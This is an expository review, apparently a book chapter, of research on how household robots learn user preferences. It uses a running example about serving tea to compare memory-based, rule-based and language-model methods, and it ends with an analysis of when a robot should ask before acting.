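Three predictors each estimate how likely it is that a given action is acceptable. The first is a memory that looks up the three most similar scenes where the robot received a verdict on the same action. The second holds about 1,800 explicit rules for each site. Some concern an object's colour or kind, and others its position, such as "the leftmost one". Some are conditional, with one rule for when a certain object is on the table and another for when it isn't. The robot updates the rules' probabilities much as in the tea example, with the same 5% allowance for misleading verdicts. The third, which the paper calls the open level, is a simple statistical model that looks for any weighted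 combination of facts about the scene that fits the verdicts. It can therefore pick up some patterns missing from the list of rules, as the empty stomach was missing from the list of four.

CRAFT then takes a weighted average of the three estimates. The rules start with a weight of 0.6 and the other two predictors with 0.2 each. After each verdict, the robot multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability it had assigned to that verdict beforehand, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the rules had assigned the verdict a probability of 0.8 and memory 0.4, the rules' weight doubles relative to memory's.

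If the robot already has a verdict on the same action in a nearly identical scene, it skips the averaging and relies on memory alone. The weights reflect success over all past jobs, so a robot that has seen many new scenes may weight its rules heavily. When an old scene returns, those rules could outweigh the user's earlier verdict on it, even when the robot has misjudged a colour or a distance and is applying a good rule to the wrong facts. In the kitchen, if she refused this tea at this hour yesterday and nothing seems to have changed, her refusal is better evidence than a theory about caffeine. Zhang and colleagues call the whole arrangement the scope ladder.

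Finally, the robot takes the action with the highest estimate, or does nothing if that estimate is below 0.5. Versions that are allowed to ask do so when that estimate is between 0.25 and 0.75. The estimate for bringing the afternoon tea is 0.81, so the robot would bring it without asking.

### What the ladder gains over memory alone

The main study used 150 simulated tabletop sites, each with a fixed hidden rule. The robot did 40 jobs at each site. On the first four, it learned which of the possible actions were acceptable. On the other 36, it scored 1 for an acceptable action, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for holding off. To make the test harder, Zhang and colleagues removed the true rule's whole family from the robot's list of candidate rules, so the robot could at best find a substitute that usually gave the same answer.

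In one version of the test, every scene was new, and in the other, about 62% of the jobs repeated an earlier scene. The table gives the average score per job.

| Method | New scenes | Repeated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 0.490 | 0.597 |
| Scope ladder | 0.564 | 0.650 |
| Memory alone, with questions | 0.532 | 0.651 |
| Scope ladder, with questions | 0.583 | 0.681 |
| Oracle that knows the true rule | 0.864 | 0.853 |

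The ladder's lead of 0.074 on new scenes is modest, amounting to less than three points over 36 jobs. It seems reliable because Zhang and colleagues set their criteria for success before the study, and the ladder also led by 0.081 and 0.060 on two further sets of 150 sites.

Each robot could ask up to three questions per site, losing 0.5 points each time, and each answer covered every possible action in the scene. The robot using the ladder asked fewer questions than the one using memory alone, 1.65 against 2.79 on new scenes and 1.31 against 2.15 on repeated scenes. It also took 14% fewer wrong actions on new scenes and 27% fewer on repeated ones. Both robots completed the same number of acceptable actions on repeated scenes, so the ladder led there only because it made fewer mistakes and asked fewer questions.

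In a separate study on 150 other sites, the rules and the open learner together scored 0.551 on new scenes without any memory, compared with 0.492 for memory alone. When the test included repeated scenes, they scored 0.621 and memory alone scored 0.653. Averaging all three predictors gave 0.656, about the same as memory alone. Using memory's prediction for nearly identical scenes raised the score to 0.699. A robot in a kitchen needs both abilities, because most breakfasts are much like the previous day's, but some differ, such as when there is a guest.

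Even so, the robot stayed far below the oracle, which again scored about 0.86. The oracle presumably falls short of 1 because some scenes offer no acceptable action. Part of the gap between the robot and the oracle came from poor vision. When the researchers gave the rules and the open learner the true facts about each new scene instead of the robot's own perceptions, their score rose from 0.551 to 0.682, a larger gain than the ladder's lead over memory. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap of 0.179 to the missing rule families and to the robot seeing verdicts only on its own actions.

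The robot did much worse when the hidden rule was of a kind that its list couldn't express. On new scenes, the ladder then scored 0.263, memory alone 0.231 and the oracle 0.478. The open learner was supposed to cover such cases but evidently covers only a few. A user with an unusual reason for refusing tea would pose the same difficulty.

### When the rule changes without notice

At some sites the hidden rule changed halfway through without the robot being told. Giving memory priority then became a weakness on repeated scenes, because the robot kept using verdicts from before the change. In the main study, without questions, the ladder scored 0.298 after the change and memory alone scored 0.317. In the component study the ladder scored 0.372 and memory alone 0.351, so the two are probably about equal here. Both were far below the oracle's score of almost 0.9. On new scenes, where the robot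 had no old verdicts to reuse, the ladder scored 0.167 higher than memory alone when both could ask questions.

Zhang and colleagues also tried deleting stale records. When the user rejected an action, the robot deleted its earlier records of her accepting that action in scenes that looked the same. At sites where the rule changed, this raised the score after the change from 0.351 to 0.378, closing about 5% of the gap to the oracle. It did no harm at sites where the rule stayed fixed.

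Deleting memories does little if the explicit rules are also out of date. Under plain Bayesian updating, each refused coffee cancels only one accepted coffee. If the tea drinker has accepted coffee on thirty mornings and then gives up caffeine, the robot needs thirty refusals to get back to its priors. CRAFT reduces this delay by moving 0.2% of the total probability back towards the priors before each job, so no rule becomes too improbable to recover quickly. With the four tea rules, the probability that coffee is acceptable would then fall to 0.98 after one refusal, 0.71 after two and 0.12 after three.

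CRAFT's much longer list of rules can take longer to reflect a change of mind, because many of the rules may still support the old choice. In an early demonstration, a simulated arm had to put a bowl on a white plate for six jobs and on a blue plate from then on. After the switch, it chose the white plate three more times and had all three placements rejected. The other three jobs after the switch failed because the arm couldn't find the bowl. Its confidence in the white plate had fallen only to about 0.84, which was too high to trigger a question. No two scenes were similar enough for CRAFT to use its memory instead of the rules, so the wrong choices came from the rules.

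### Letting a language model choose the scope

A person who corrects a robot out loud usually gives it more than a yes or no. DROC (Distillation and Retrieval of Online Corrections) uses a language model to draw general lessons from these corrections. In *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections*, Zha, Cui and colleagues (2023) tested it on a real robot arm, with GPT-4 as the language model.

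When someone interrupts the robot, GPT-4 first classifies the correction as being about the plan ("You should open the drawer first") or a movement ("move a little bit to the right"). When the task or movement is finished, GPT-4 identifies knowledge from the exchange that would be useful in similar tasks and stores it. From the correction about the drawer, the robot can learn that it has only one arm and must open the drawer before it picks up the scissors. Preferences such as "The user prefer milk to coke" go into the same store. For a new task, GPT-4 retrieves the stored lessons that seem relevant. Where words aren't enough, the robot also compares how objects look, so that it reuses its experience with a drawer that has the same kind of handle.

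Two of the seven scenarios for plan-level corrections involved preferences. In one, the robot was putting away scissors when it learned that the user wants stationery in the white drawer, and it then had to clear a table. In the other, it was fetching coffee when it learned that the user doesn't drink coffee black, and it then had to make a cup. On the new tasks that tested preferences, DROC needed 0.5 corrections on average, compared with 1 for a version that only looked up old plans. For the other kinds of knowledge, DROC needed between 0 and 0.67, and the simpler version between 1.33 and 1.5. These averages come from only three trials per scenario. Three of the authors acted as the users, at least in the tests of movement.

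The old lesson was useful in all of these new plan-level tasks, so a robot that applied every lesson everywhere could have done just as well. DROC also treats preferences as knowledge that it can retrieve for any task. This works for "doesn't drink black coffee", but a note that reads "doesn't like tea" would also be retrieved at four in the afternoon.

In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) found this kind of overreach in chatbots. When they put a remark such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" into a model's instructions, the model also changed its behaviour where the remark was irrelevant. To reduce this, they had GPT-4 write example requests inside the scope of a remark and near misses just outside it. For the remark that Python coding questions should get only code in reply, a request for a simple Python program is inside the scope, and a question about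 whether Python or Julia is more popular is a near miss. They then trained the model to change its answers to the requests inside the scope and keep its old answers to the near misses and to unrelated requests. This reduced overgeneralisation by 30%, while the model followed the remarks about as well as before. For the tea remark, the near misses would include coffee at eight and tea at four. But GPT-4 chose the boundary, so the method is limited by how well GPT-4 guesses what the user meant.

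Language models can also generalize too little. When Zhang and colleagues had a small language model write rules from bare verdicts, most of its rules were too narrow, and it scored 0.235 lower on new scenes than an earlier version of the ladder. A frontier model did better in a small trial.

Newer robots deliberately broaden corrections. The system in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026) can turn "you hit the table while you were moving" into an instruction to stay at a safe height above the table, which also applies to other tasks. Lee, Dennler and colleagues describe a similar step in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026). When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", their system adds distance from the laptop to the features the robot considers, broadens it to cover all electronics, and drops a bowl-related feature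 that no longer matters. In a simulated test that required only the broadening, it scored 0.91 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible behaviour) to 1 (the best), compared with 0.59 for a method that could only add features.

Twelve people also corrected a simulated arm with this system and rated it above two alternatives. Their corrections reflected preferences that the researchers had assigned and most people would share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the system's common-sense reasoning fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. From "I don't like tea in the morning", a language model might well guess that caffeine is the problem. That would be a good guess about people in general, but wrong for a user who drinks coffee every morning.

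### The ladder against language models

Zhang and colleagues compared the ladder with agents based on a frontier language model, gpt-6.1-sol. A simulated humanoid had to choose which block or cup to push across a table. Each method did 120 scored jobs in six series, and the hidden rule changed partway through three of the series. One agent could edit its notes on the rules, and it also had examples of past verdicts and a log of its own experience. Another, an adaptation of DROC, could add lessons to its list but not remove them. A separate comparison, on new scenes, tested the ladder against an adaptation of CarryOn, a system whose notes about the user and the scene can be overwritten or deleted.

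| Method | Jobs completed acceptably, of 120 | Wrong actions started | Questions | Completed acceptably after a change, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope ladder | 96 | 13 | 6 | 21 |
| Language model with editable notes | 94 | 9 | 11 | 23 |
| DROC adaptation | 93 | 13 | 12 | 19 |
| Scope ladder, fresh scenes | 96 | 12 | 7 | 17 |
| CarryOn adaptation, fresh scenes | 90 | 9 | 17 | 22 |

Whether the ladder or the agent with editable notes does better depends on how annoying a question is. Suppose a method gains a point for each acceptable job, loses one for each wrong job it completes, and loses *c* for each question. The ladder then scores 84 − 6*c* and the agent 86 − 11*c*, so the agent is ahead if *c* is less than 0.4. The agent also failed seven jobs by exceeding the 60-second limit, and the CarryOn adaptation failed nine that way. A faster model, or a more patient user, might reverse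 the order in the first column. With only six series in each comparison, differences of a few jobs could easily be due to chance.

The last column suggests that editable notes help after a preference changes. In that column, the two agents that could rewrite their notes did better than the ladder, while the DROC adaptation, which could only add to its list, did worse than the ladder on the same scenes. However, some actions were acceptable under both the old and new rules, so a method could succeed after a change without detecting it.

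The DROC adaptation also lacked the spoken corrections that DROC was designed for. It received only verdicts and, when it asked, a list of acceptable actions. In a real home, the person might have said, "Not there, I'll knock it over my laptop," and the robot would have had much less reason to think the edge of the table was the problem.

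## How can a robot turn examples, reasons and answers into general rules?

People often give a robot examples without reasons. For instance, a user may put a shirt in the drawer or leave a cup of tea untouched. The robot can store every such event, but it needs a general rule to handle a shirt or drink it hasn't seen before.

Language models have for some time been able to turn examples into general rules. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) gave a version of GPT-3 a few examples of where one person keeps things. In the paper's illustration, a yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt go in the closet. The model summarised this as light-coloured clothes in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes in the closet. It then used only the summary to place new clothes, putting black socks in the closet and a beige shirt in the drawer.

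On 96 written scenarios, this method put 91.2% of new objects in the right place. When the model went straight from the examples to the new objects, without a summary, it placed 78.5% correctly. With summaries written by people, it placed 97.5% correctly, so some of the model's own rules were wrong. Those rules even gave the wrong place for about 8% of the objects in the examples, although the user had just said where they go. A robot should therefore keep the examples as well as the rule, as CRAFT does with its memory of past verdicts.

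Wu and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot, which put away 85% of the objects it found on the floor in eight test scenarios. Its failures came from errors in seeing and gripping the objects, not from the rules.

A summary can also lose an exception. The model summed up a rule for handling the same four pieces of clothing as placing shirts and tossing socks, but in the paper's examples for this rule, the robot tosses the dark purple shirt. This may be a misprint, but a robot could easily lose a real exception at breakfast. If the user refuses tea on nine mornings and drinks it on the tenth because she has a cold, "no tea in the morning" is a fair summary that omits what she did when she had a cold.

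### What examples leave open

The four placements also fit a different rule, that dark shirts go in the closet and everything else goes in the drawer. Under this rule, black socks belong in the drawer. The examples include no dark socks, so they don't show which rule is right. The user could clarify this in a few words, for instance by explaining that the dark shirts are for work and need hangers.

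This kind of inference is still hard for current models. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues built a benchmark to test it in a simulated home. A model gets three recordings of a user's chores, then a vague instruction such as "prepare an apple" in a new room, and has to work out which of the user's habits applies. GPT-5.5 named the right preference 85% of the time from written logs of the user's actions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 58% of the time from video.

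Both models planned better when they stated the preference first. For preferences about where things go and how to handle them, the correct plan had about 16 steps, and GPT-5.5's plans differed from it by 6.1 steps on average. The difference fell to 2.4 steps when the model first wrote down the preference it had inferred, and to 0.1 when the researchers supplied the correct preference, so the model can evidently follow a rule once it has one. Much of the gain from stating the preference also appeared when the model only had to consider it silently, but a written rule has the advantage that the user can read it.

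These scores may overstate how much the models learn from the recordings. GPT-5.5 named 92% of the preferences about places and handling with the recordings and 82% without them, so a model must be able to guess most of these preferences from common sense, such as where food usually goes. Preferences about the order of chores were harder to guess, and the recordings raised accuracy on them from 19% to 78%.

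When two features always occur together in the examples, the model's existing biases determine which one goes into the rule. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models favour a person's values or surface features when they predict her choices. In one item, a user is choosing an AI tool to review contracts. She picks one that always tries to avoid harming people and always adapts to its user, over one that corrects its past errors and never adapts. The researchers then swap the surface features, so that the harm-avoiding tool never adapts and the error-correcting one always does, and the model has to predict which she would choose.

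The score is the share of cases in which the model predicts that she will follow her values. A model that favored neither her values nor the surface feature would score 0.5. The average over nine models was 0.30, so they mostly predicted that she would follow the surface feature. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the average only to 0.33, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.25. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that this reasoning often mentioned the surface features, which may have drawn even more attention to them.

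Showing the models more choices made no difference. It shouldn't have in this test, because every choice fitted both explanations, just as the three refused teas did.

The 0.30 score shouldn't be read as a 70% error rate, because the value-based choice isn't always the more reasonable prediction. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept this, and call the perfect overlap a worst case. In a home, the value-based prediction is often less reasonable, since a user who always takes the blue mug may simply like blue. There is also no human score for comparison. The people who checked the items predicted the value-based choice 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them what the user valued. The models, from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 families, are also old by now.

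Still, the result suggests that the robot could learn the wrong rule for the tea drinker. On her working days, the early hour and the empty stomach always go together. Every log entry includes the time, but the robot may not even record whether she has eaten. A model that favours the most visible feature will therefore link her preference to the time rather than to her empty stomach.

### What a reason adds

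If the user says, "Tea is too harsh before I've eaten," the robot has reason to think that the preference depends on an empty stomach rather than the hour. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a robot to learn from such reasons. In its example, a person who wants a box for storing toys always prefers a large red box to a small blue one. A robot that sees only these choices may learn to fetch red boxes. If the person gives the larger size as the reason, the robot can tell that size matters.

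The system represents each movement of the robot as a vector φ, which is a list of numbers, and the stated reason as another vector ψ. It then splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

> φ = φ∥ + φ⊥, where φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

Training pushes the part along the reason, φ∥, to account for the person's choice. It also pushes the remainder, φ⊥, to score both options equally, so that only φ∥ can explain the choice.

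In a simplified example, a robot describes each drink by two numbers, for caffeine and heat, so hot tea is (1, 1) and cold juice is (0, 0). The user picks the juice "because it has no caffeine", so the reason points along (1, 0). Tea then splits into a part along the reason, (1, 0), and a remainder, (0, 1), while both parts are zero for juice. The two drinks' remainders must score the same, which is possible only if heat has no effect on the score, so the robot attributes the whole preference to caffeine. Without the reason, it could have divided the preference between caffeine and heat in any proportion.

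Hwang and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube was always the same colour during training, and the researchers swapped the colours for the test. After training on two tasks, a system without reasons correctly identified the better of two pick-up movements in 60% of the test pairs, compared with 82% for a system with reasons. The gap was larger when the systems worked from camera images, at 17% without reasons and 71% with them, because the version without reasons mostly followed the colour.

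The user wouldn't have to explain every choice, since accuracy on the pick-up task was still 78% when only a quarter of the choices came with reasons. But a program wrote all the reasons, and they were all true. People may give only one of several reasons, or the one that is easiest to say. If the user avoids tea for both its caffeine and its taste but mentions only the caffeine, a robot that assumes this is her only reason will bring her decaffeinated tea. Hwang and colleagues also built a looser version, in which the stated reason has to outweigh everything else but needn't explain the whole choice. It did better than the strict version in tests with several different reasons and a misleading background colour, which suggests it would suit a home better.

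### Five people explain what a robot may do

TAACo (Task Adaptation using Abstract Concepts), an earlier system, started from reasons given by real people. In *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, Patel and Chernova (2024) interviewed five people aged 65 to 85, covering 74 to 85 household tasks with each. For each task, they asked what the robot should do, why, whether the answer would change under certain conditions, and where else it would apply. The robot could do the task now, do it later, remind the person about it, or leave it alone.

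Many of the answers were defaults with exceptions:

| Task | Usual answer | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Watering the plants | Do it now | At weekends, remind me |
| Putting away pots and pans | Do it now | If I'm asleep, do it later |
| Folding laundry and putting it away | Do it now | If I'm near the closet, do it later |
| Turning on the stove | Leave it alone | None |

The reasons were usually more general than the answers. The person who didn't want the pots put away at night said that the robot "shouldn't cause ruckus when I'm asleep". That reason would apply equally to vacuuming. The person who made the laundry exception had a closet in a tight space and didn't want the robot moving around nearby.

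The participants would have needed an average of 76.5 explicit rules per 100 scenarios to write down their preferences. Rules that specific save little over a list of answers, and they seldom cover new tasks. The robot couldn't reuse another household's rules either, because the five participants agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict.

TAACo therefore looks for a pattern in the reasons. It describes each task by abstract concepts, such as whether the action is noisy, whether an object is fragile or whether the chore is mundane. GPT-4 rates from 1 to 10 how well each concept fits the action, the wider activity, the objects and the rooms involved. If a user's reason isn't already among the concepts, the system adds it, and each person ended up with 23 to 27 concepts. A small neural network, trained only on that person's answers, combines the ratings with eight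 yes/no facts about the situation, such as whether the user is asleep or has guests. It learns to predict the person's answer and to give the most weight to the concepts and conditions the person mentioned.

For the tea drinker, the robot could add "harsh on an empty stomach" and have the language model rate every drink for it. Orange juice looked like a safe replacement when caffeine and heat were the only suspected problems. The model would probably rate it as harsh, so the robot would hold it back until she had eaten, even though she has never mentioned juice.

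After 40 answers from a person, TAACo predicted the right response to new tasks 71% of the time. Its accuracy was 16% higher than that of GPT-4, which received the same answers and reasons, and 54% higher than that of a system that turned the answers into explicit rules, few of which applied to any new task. When Patel and Chernova left the users' reasons out of the training, TAACo's accuracy fell from 70.9% to 64.4%, and when they removed the concepts, it fell to 58.5%. The study had only five participants, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain, but the results suggest that the reasons and the concepts both helped.

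Most of the remaining errors came from GPT-4's ratings. When the researchers corrected the ratings to match the users' own reasons, accuracy rose to 89%. In one error, TAACo should have put off the job with the pots and pans because the user was asleep, but it decided not to do it at all because GPT-4 had rated a pot as something that involves an open flame.

A newer model would probably not make that mistake, but people also disagree about what a concept covers. One participant was "particular about cooking" and so wouldn't let the robot mix cake batter, while another was happy for it to follow a recipe. The robot can't work out from a single rating whether mixing batter is the sort of cooking a given person is particular about. TAACo also had trouble when several conditions had to hold at once, as with the laundry, the tight closet and the person standing beside it. It could have the same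 trouble with "No tea when I'm on an early shift and haven't eaten".

### Keeping the reason with the rule

Some newer systems record the reason with each rule. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, showed ten adults with paralysis videos of a robot fetching things for a meal. The participants said or typed whatever they thought, in 4 to 226 words. A language model turned each person's comments into defaults, exceptions and reasons. For example, the robot should normally keep a medium distance from the person but stay farther away when it approaches from the side, because the person felt uncomfortable when it came close.

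Talking took the participants about six minutes. When they compared pairs of robot behaviours instead, they finished about 41 of the 153 pairs before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes.

The model then converted the written preferences into decision trees, which are chains of yes/no questions that end in a setting for the robot. Two experts traced all 42 preferences into the trees and found every one intact, but the trees covered only the robot's speed, its distance and how often it notified the user. The trees also leave out the reasons for the preferences. A robot that follows only the tree couldn't work out, for example, that someone who dislikes being approached from the side may also dislike the robot parking there. It would need the written preferences for that.

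### Asking about what is still undecided

The robot can also ask for information it lacks, and its question is more useful if it tells the user what it is unsure about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm names the feature it is unsure about before asking a person for a demonstration. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the same idea to questions that offer a choice. Our robot might say, "I don't know whether you're avoiding caffeine or hot drinks. Would you rather have iced tea or cocoa?"

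CLIPR (Conversational Learning for Inferring Preferences and Reasoning) builds its whole list of rules from a conversation. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) first give it about ten sample requests, each with several possible actions but no indication of which one the user would like. For example, a request for a drink with a sandwich might list iced green tea, water and coffee.

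A language model lists the ways in which the options differ, such as temperature, sweetness and healthiness. It removes those the conversation has already settled and generates a question for the user about one that remains. It repeats this until it assesses its information as sufficient or runs out of questions. It then writes a numbered list of rules, which the robot uses to make later decisions.

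This keeps the questions relevant, but the samples also limit what the robot can discover. If no sample request mentions whether the user has eaten, the model is unlikely to ask about an empty stomach. It might ask about temperature, caffeine and time of day, and then determine that it has enough information.

Hyk and Saisubramanian compared CLIPR with several other methods, including TidyBot's summaries. GATE also asks the user questions, but it keeps the transcript instead of writing rules. CIPHER infers preferences from the user's corrections. The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched the user's preferences.

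| Method | Kitchen requests | Tidying | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR: rules from a conversation | 83.3 | 47.8 | 67.1 |
| TidyBot: rules from examples with answers | 75.3 | 35.5 | 31.0 |
| Examples with answers, no rules | 82.8 | 38.1 | 27.4 |
| GATE: transcript, no rules | 64.0 | 33.8 | 60.3 |
| CIPHER: corrections (better version) | 72.8 | 44.4 | 57.7 |
| No information about the user | 50.3 | 28.0 | 30.8 |

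CLIPR and GATE both learn by asking, but CLIPR turns the conversation into rules. It beat GATE by 19 points on kitchen requests, 14 on tidying and 7 on fetching, which suggests that the rules help. A handful of examples with answers did about as well as CLIPR on kitchen requests but badly on fetching, probably because the simulated user there had strict rankings, such as Coke before Pepsi before Sprite. A user can state such a ranking in one sentence, but a few examples show little of it. CLIPR also needed up to 96% fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER.

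All these scores are averages over four language models, now about a year old, and results varied a good deal between models. Another language model played the user and answered from a fixed list of preferences, so the tests didn't include users who forget a preference or realize halfway through that they had never thought about the question.

CLIPR was less accurate with real people than with a simulated user. Thirty participants aged 18 to 30 answered up to five questions about their kitchen preferences, and the robot then chose what to do in 55 written scenarios. CLIPR was right in 84.0% of the scenarios that resembled its samples and 87.3% of those that didn't, compared with 94.6% and 97.6% with a simulated user on the same scenarios. GATE did clearly worse than CLIPR in the familiar scenarios, at 69.5%, but about as well in the unfamiliar ones, at 85.3%. Participants found that CLIPR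 took less effort than the other two methods, and 29 of the 30 agreed that its rules represented their preferences accurately.

### How 2 p.m. became lunchtime

A user can agree with a list of rules without checking every word. An excerpt from the study shows how a condition can change when a language model rewrites it, and an example in the paper's appendix contains a similar change.

| What the user said | The rule that CLIPR wrote |
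|---|---|
| "Avoid caffeine after 2 pm." | "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch; morning is fine." |
| "Avoid caffeine after lunch." | "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch (12pm); morning is fine." |

In the excerpt from the study, the model replaced a time with a meal. If this user has lunch at noon and asks for a drink at one, the rule forbids an iced coffee she would have been happy with. If she has a late lunch on Sunday, the rule allows caffeine at half past two, when she doesn't want it. In the appendix, the model did the reverse and tied a meal to a fixed time. Either rule would look right to a user who normally eats at about that time.

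The appendix continues with a request for a drink at three in the afternoon, when the kitchen has iced tea, hot coffee and cola. The model picks the iced tea, calling it "non-caffeinated style", and rates its confidence at 9 out of 10. Ordinary iced tea contains caffeine, as do coffee and most colas, so none of the three drinks fits the rule. Iced tea may still be the best of them, because the user likes cold drinks that aren't too sweet. But the model should have flagged that its choice broke the rule, so that the robot could offer water or ask the user.

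A robot could avoid shifts in wording by copying times and other conditions exactly as the user gave them. If it needs a clock time for "after lunch", it can store its guess separately and mark it as a guess.

### Testing a new rule against old decisions

CLIPR can also repair its rules. The user accepts or rejects each decision, and CLIPR tracks its accuracy in each batch. If a batch's accuracy falls more than 1.5 standard deviations below the average so far, a language model checks whether the failures point to a gap in the rules. With an average of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.10, for example, it would check any batch below 0.70. If it finds a gap, it generates a question for the user and proposes a revised list of rules.

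CLIPR compares the new list with the old one on the decisions it has made since the last accepted revision, and adopts the new list only if that list gets at least as many right. To test this safeguard, Hyk and Saisubramanian had a simulated user give misleading answers. CLIPR accepted 8 of the 33 revisions that followed, and it was 2 to 11 percentage points more accurate than without the safeguard.

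The test suits exceptions well because it keeps the robot from mistaking one for a new habit. Suppose the tea drinker has had 20 breakfasts since the last revision and wanted tea at only one of them, when she had a sore throat. The old rule, "no tea in the morning", gets 19 of the 20 right. If the model proposes "tea in the morning", that rule gets only one right and fails, but "no tea in the morning unless she has a sore throat" gets all 20 right and passes.

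Checking a new rule against past decisions works against her when she has changed her mind. Suppose she refused tea at the first 17 of the 20 breakfasts, then came to like it and wanted it at the last three. "Tea in the morning" is now correct, but CLIPR rejects it because it matches only three of the 20 past decisions, while the old rule matches 17. The new rule can't pass until it matches as many decisions as the old one, which takes another 14 breakfasts with the wrong drink.

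CLIPR might not even propose the new rule. If her morning drink is one decision in ten, getting it wrong lowers a batch's accuracy from 0.85 to about 0.75. That is still above the threshold of 0.70, so the robot wouldn't ask her anything.

Hyk and Saisubramanian say that they assume stable preferences and that the repairs are for mistakes in the original conversation. Their study with people also used a fixed set of preferences for all three methods, so that changing tastes could not affect the comparison. Before running such a test in a home, the robot would have to leave out decisions that no longer reflect what the user wants. To do that, it has to recognise that she has changed her mind, and roughly when.

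## When should the robot ask instead of assuming?

If the robot isn't sure whether the user wants tea, it can ask. But answering the same question every afternoon can be as much trouble for her as making the tea, so the robot has to weigh the interruption against the mistakes that asking would prevent.

Suppose it is four in the afternoon, and the robot can serve tea, ask first or do nothing. Serving tea she wants adds 1 to the robot's score, serving tea she doesn't want subtracts *c*, and asking subtracts *q* whatever the answer. She wants tea with probability *p*, and we assume for now that she always answers truthfully.

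| What the robot does | If tea is welcome | If it isn't | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves tea | 1 | −*c* | *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* |
| Asks first | 1 − *q* | −*q* | *p* − *q* |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is better than doing nothing when *q* is less than *p*, and better than serving when *q* is less than (1 − *p*)*c*. The robot should ask when both conditions hold.

After the user accepted coffee at breakfast, the probability *p* that she would welcome afternoon tea was 0.81. If an unwanted cup is as bad as a wanted one is good, *c* is 1 and (1 − *p*)*c* is 0.19. The robot should ask only if *q*, the inconvenience of a question, is below 0.19, and otherwise bring the tea. If the tea might cause an allergic reaction, *c* could be 50. Then (1 − *p*)*c* is 9.5, so the robot should not serve the tea without asking, and it should ask whenever *q* is below 0.81.

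Asking is most useful when serving and doing nothing are equally good, which happens at *p* = *c*/(1 + *c*). That is 0.5 for an ordinary cup but 0.98 when *c* is 50, so a robot that is 98% sure a drink is safe should still ask. CRAFT's rule of asking when its estimate is between 0.25 and 0.75 matches the formula for *c* = 1 and *q* = 0.25, but it would be reckless with allergies because the robot would stop asking once it was more than 75% sure.

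Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, credit this kind of calculation to Howard's earlier work on the value of information and apply it to a simulated arm that has just failed at a task. Each repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong repair adds another 10, and a question adds 3. The scripted person gives the right cause 80% of the time, an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and a wrong cause 5% of the time. With these numbers, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis is right less than 59% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, the average penalty is 7.0 for acting without asking and 5.4 for asking first. If it is right 80% of the time, the averages are 3.0 and 4.8.

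Unreliable answers reduce the value of asking most when the stakes are high. If 5% of the tea drinker's answers are wrong, the most a question is worth falls from 0.19 to 0.14 for an ordinary cup, but from 0.81 to 0.29 when an allergy is possible. The robot can also misunderstand a correct answer. When Pathak and Krishna's scripted person described the cause in everyday words instead of the wording on the model's list, one model's accuracy after asking fell from 0.79 to 0.54.

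Doing nothing may also have a downside, especially if the user has just asked for something. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) sets a penalty of 4 for refusing a clear instruction, 1 for asking about it and 20 for carrying out an unsafe one. With these and similar penalties, a robot that suspects an instruction is ambiguous should carry it out if it is more than 5/6 (about 83%) sure that the instruction is clear. If it suspects danger instead, it has to be more than 18/19 (about 95%) sure.

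### Asking about what the robot has stopped doing

The calculation so far covers a single afternoon. Over a month, the robot also learns from the user's reactions, but only if it asks or serves. Suppose it has wrongly concluded that she dislikes tea at any hour, and puts the probability that she wants tea this afternoon at 0.05. For today's cup alone, a question is worth at most 0.05, so the robot neither asks nor serves. It therefore gets no new evidence and can make the same choice every day for months.

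Suppose her taste stays the same for the next *n* afternoons, and one cup or one answer is enough to reveal it.

| What the robot believes | What happens if it doesn't ask | What a question is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Tea is probably welcome | It serves a cup and finds out | (1 − *p*)*c*, for one wrong cup avoided |
| Tea is probably unwelcome | It serves nothing and never finds out | *np*, for up to *n* missed cups |

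With 30 afternoons and *c* = 1, a question is worth 0.05 if the robot is 95% sure that tea is welcome, and 1.5 if it is 95% sure that tea is unwelcome. In the second case, the robot could also bring a cup and see what happens. This trial is worth 1.5 − 0.95 = 0.55 on average, so it is better than never offering tea again, and better than asking if the penalty for asking is above 0.95.

In one simulation in *Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm fetched books for a person in bed without knowing which books they liked or how far they could reach. A version that didn't explore, and always acted on what it had already learned, settled on the first book and handover position that pleased the user and never learned the rest. Another version ignored what it had learned while exploring, which avoided this problem but wasted time on aimless choices. The full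 system tried the options it was most unsure about, and learned better and faster than both.

The robot gets the benefit of *np* only if the answer covers all *n* afternoons. A "no" to "Would you like tea?" may only mean that she has just had coffee, whereas one answer to "Do you like tea in the afternoon?" can settle the rule for the whole month. The second question may take her longer to answer, though, and she may not know. If she has never thought about whether she likes tea at ten at night, offering her a cup then is probably more informative than asking about her habits.

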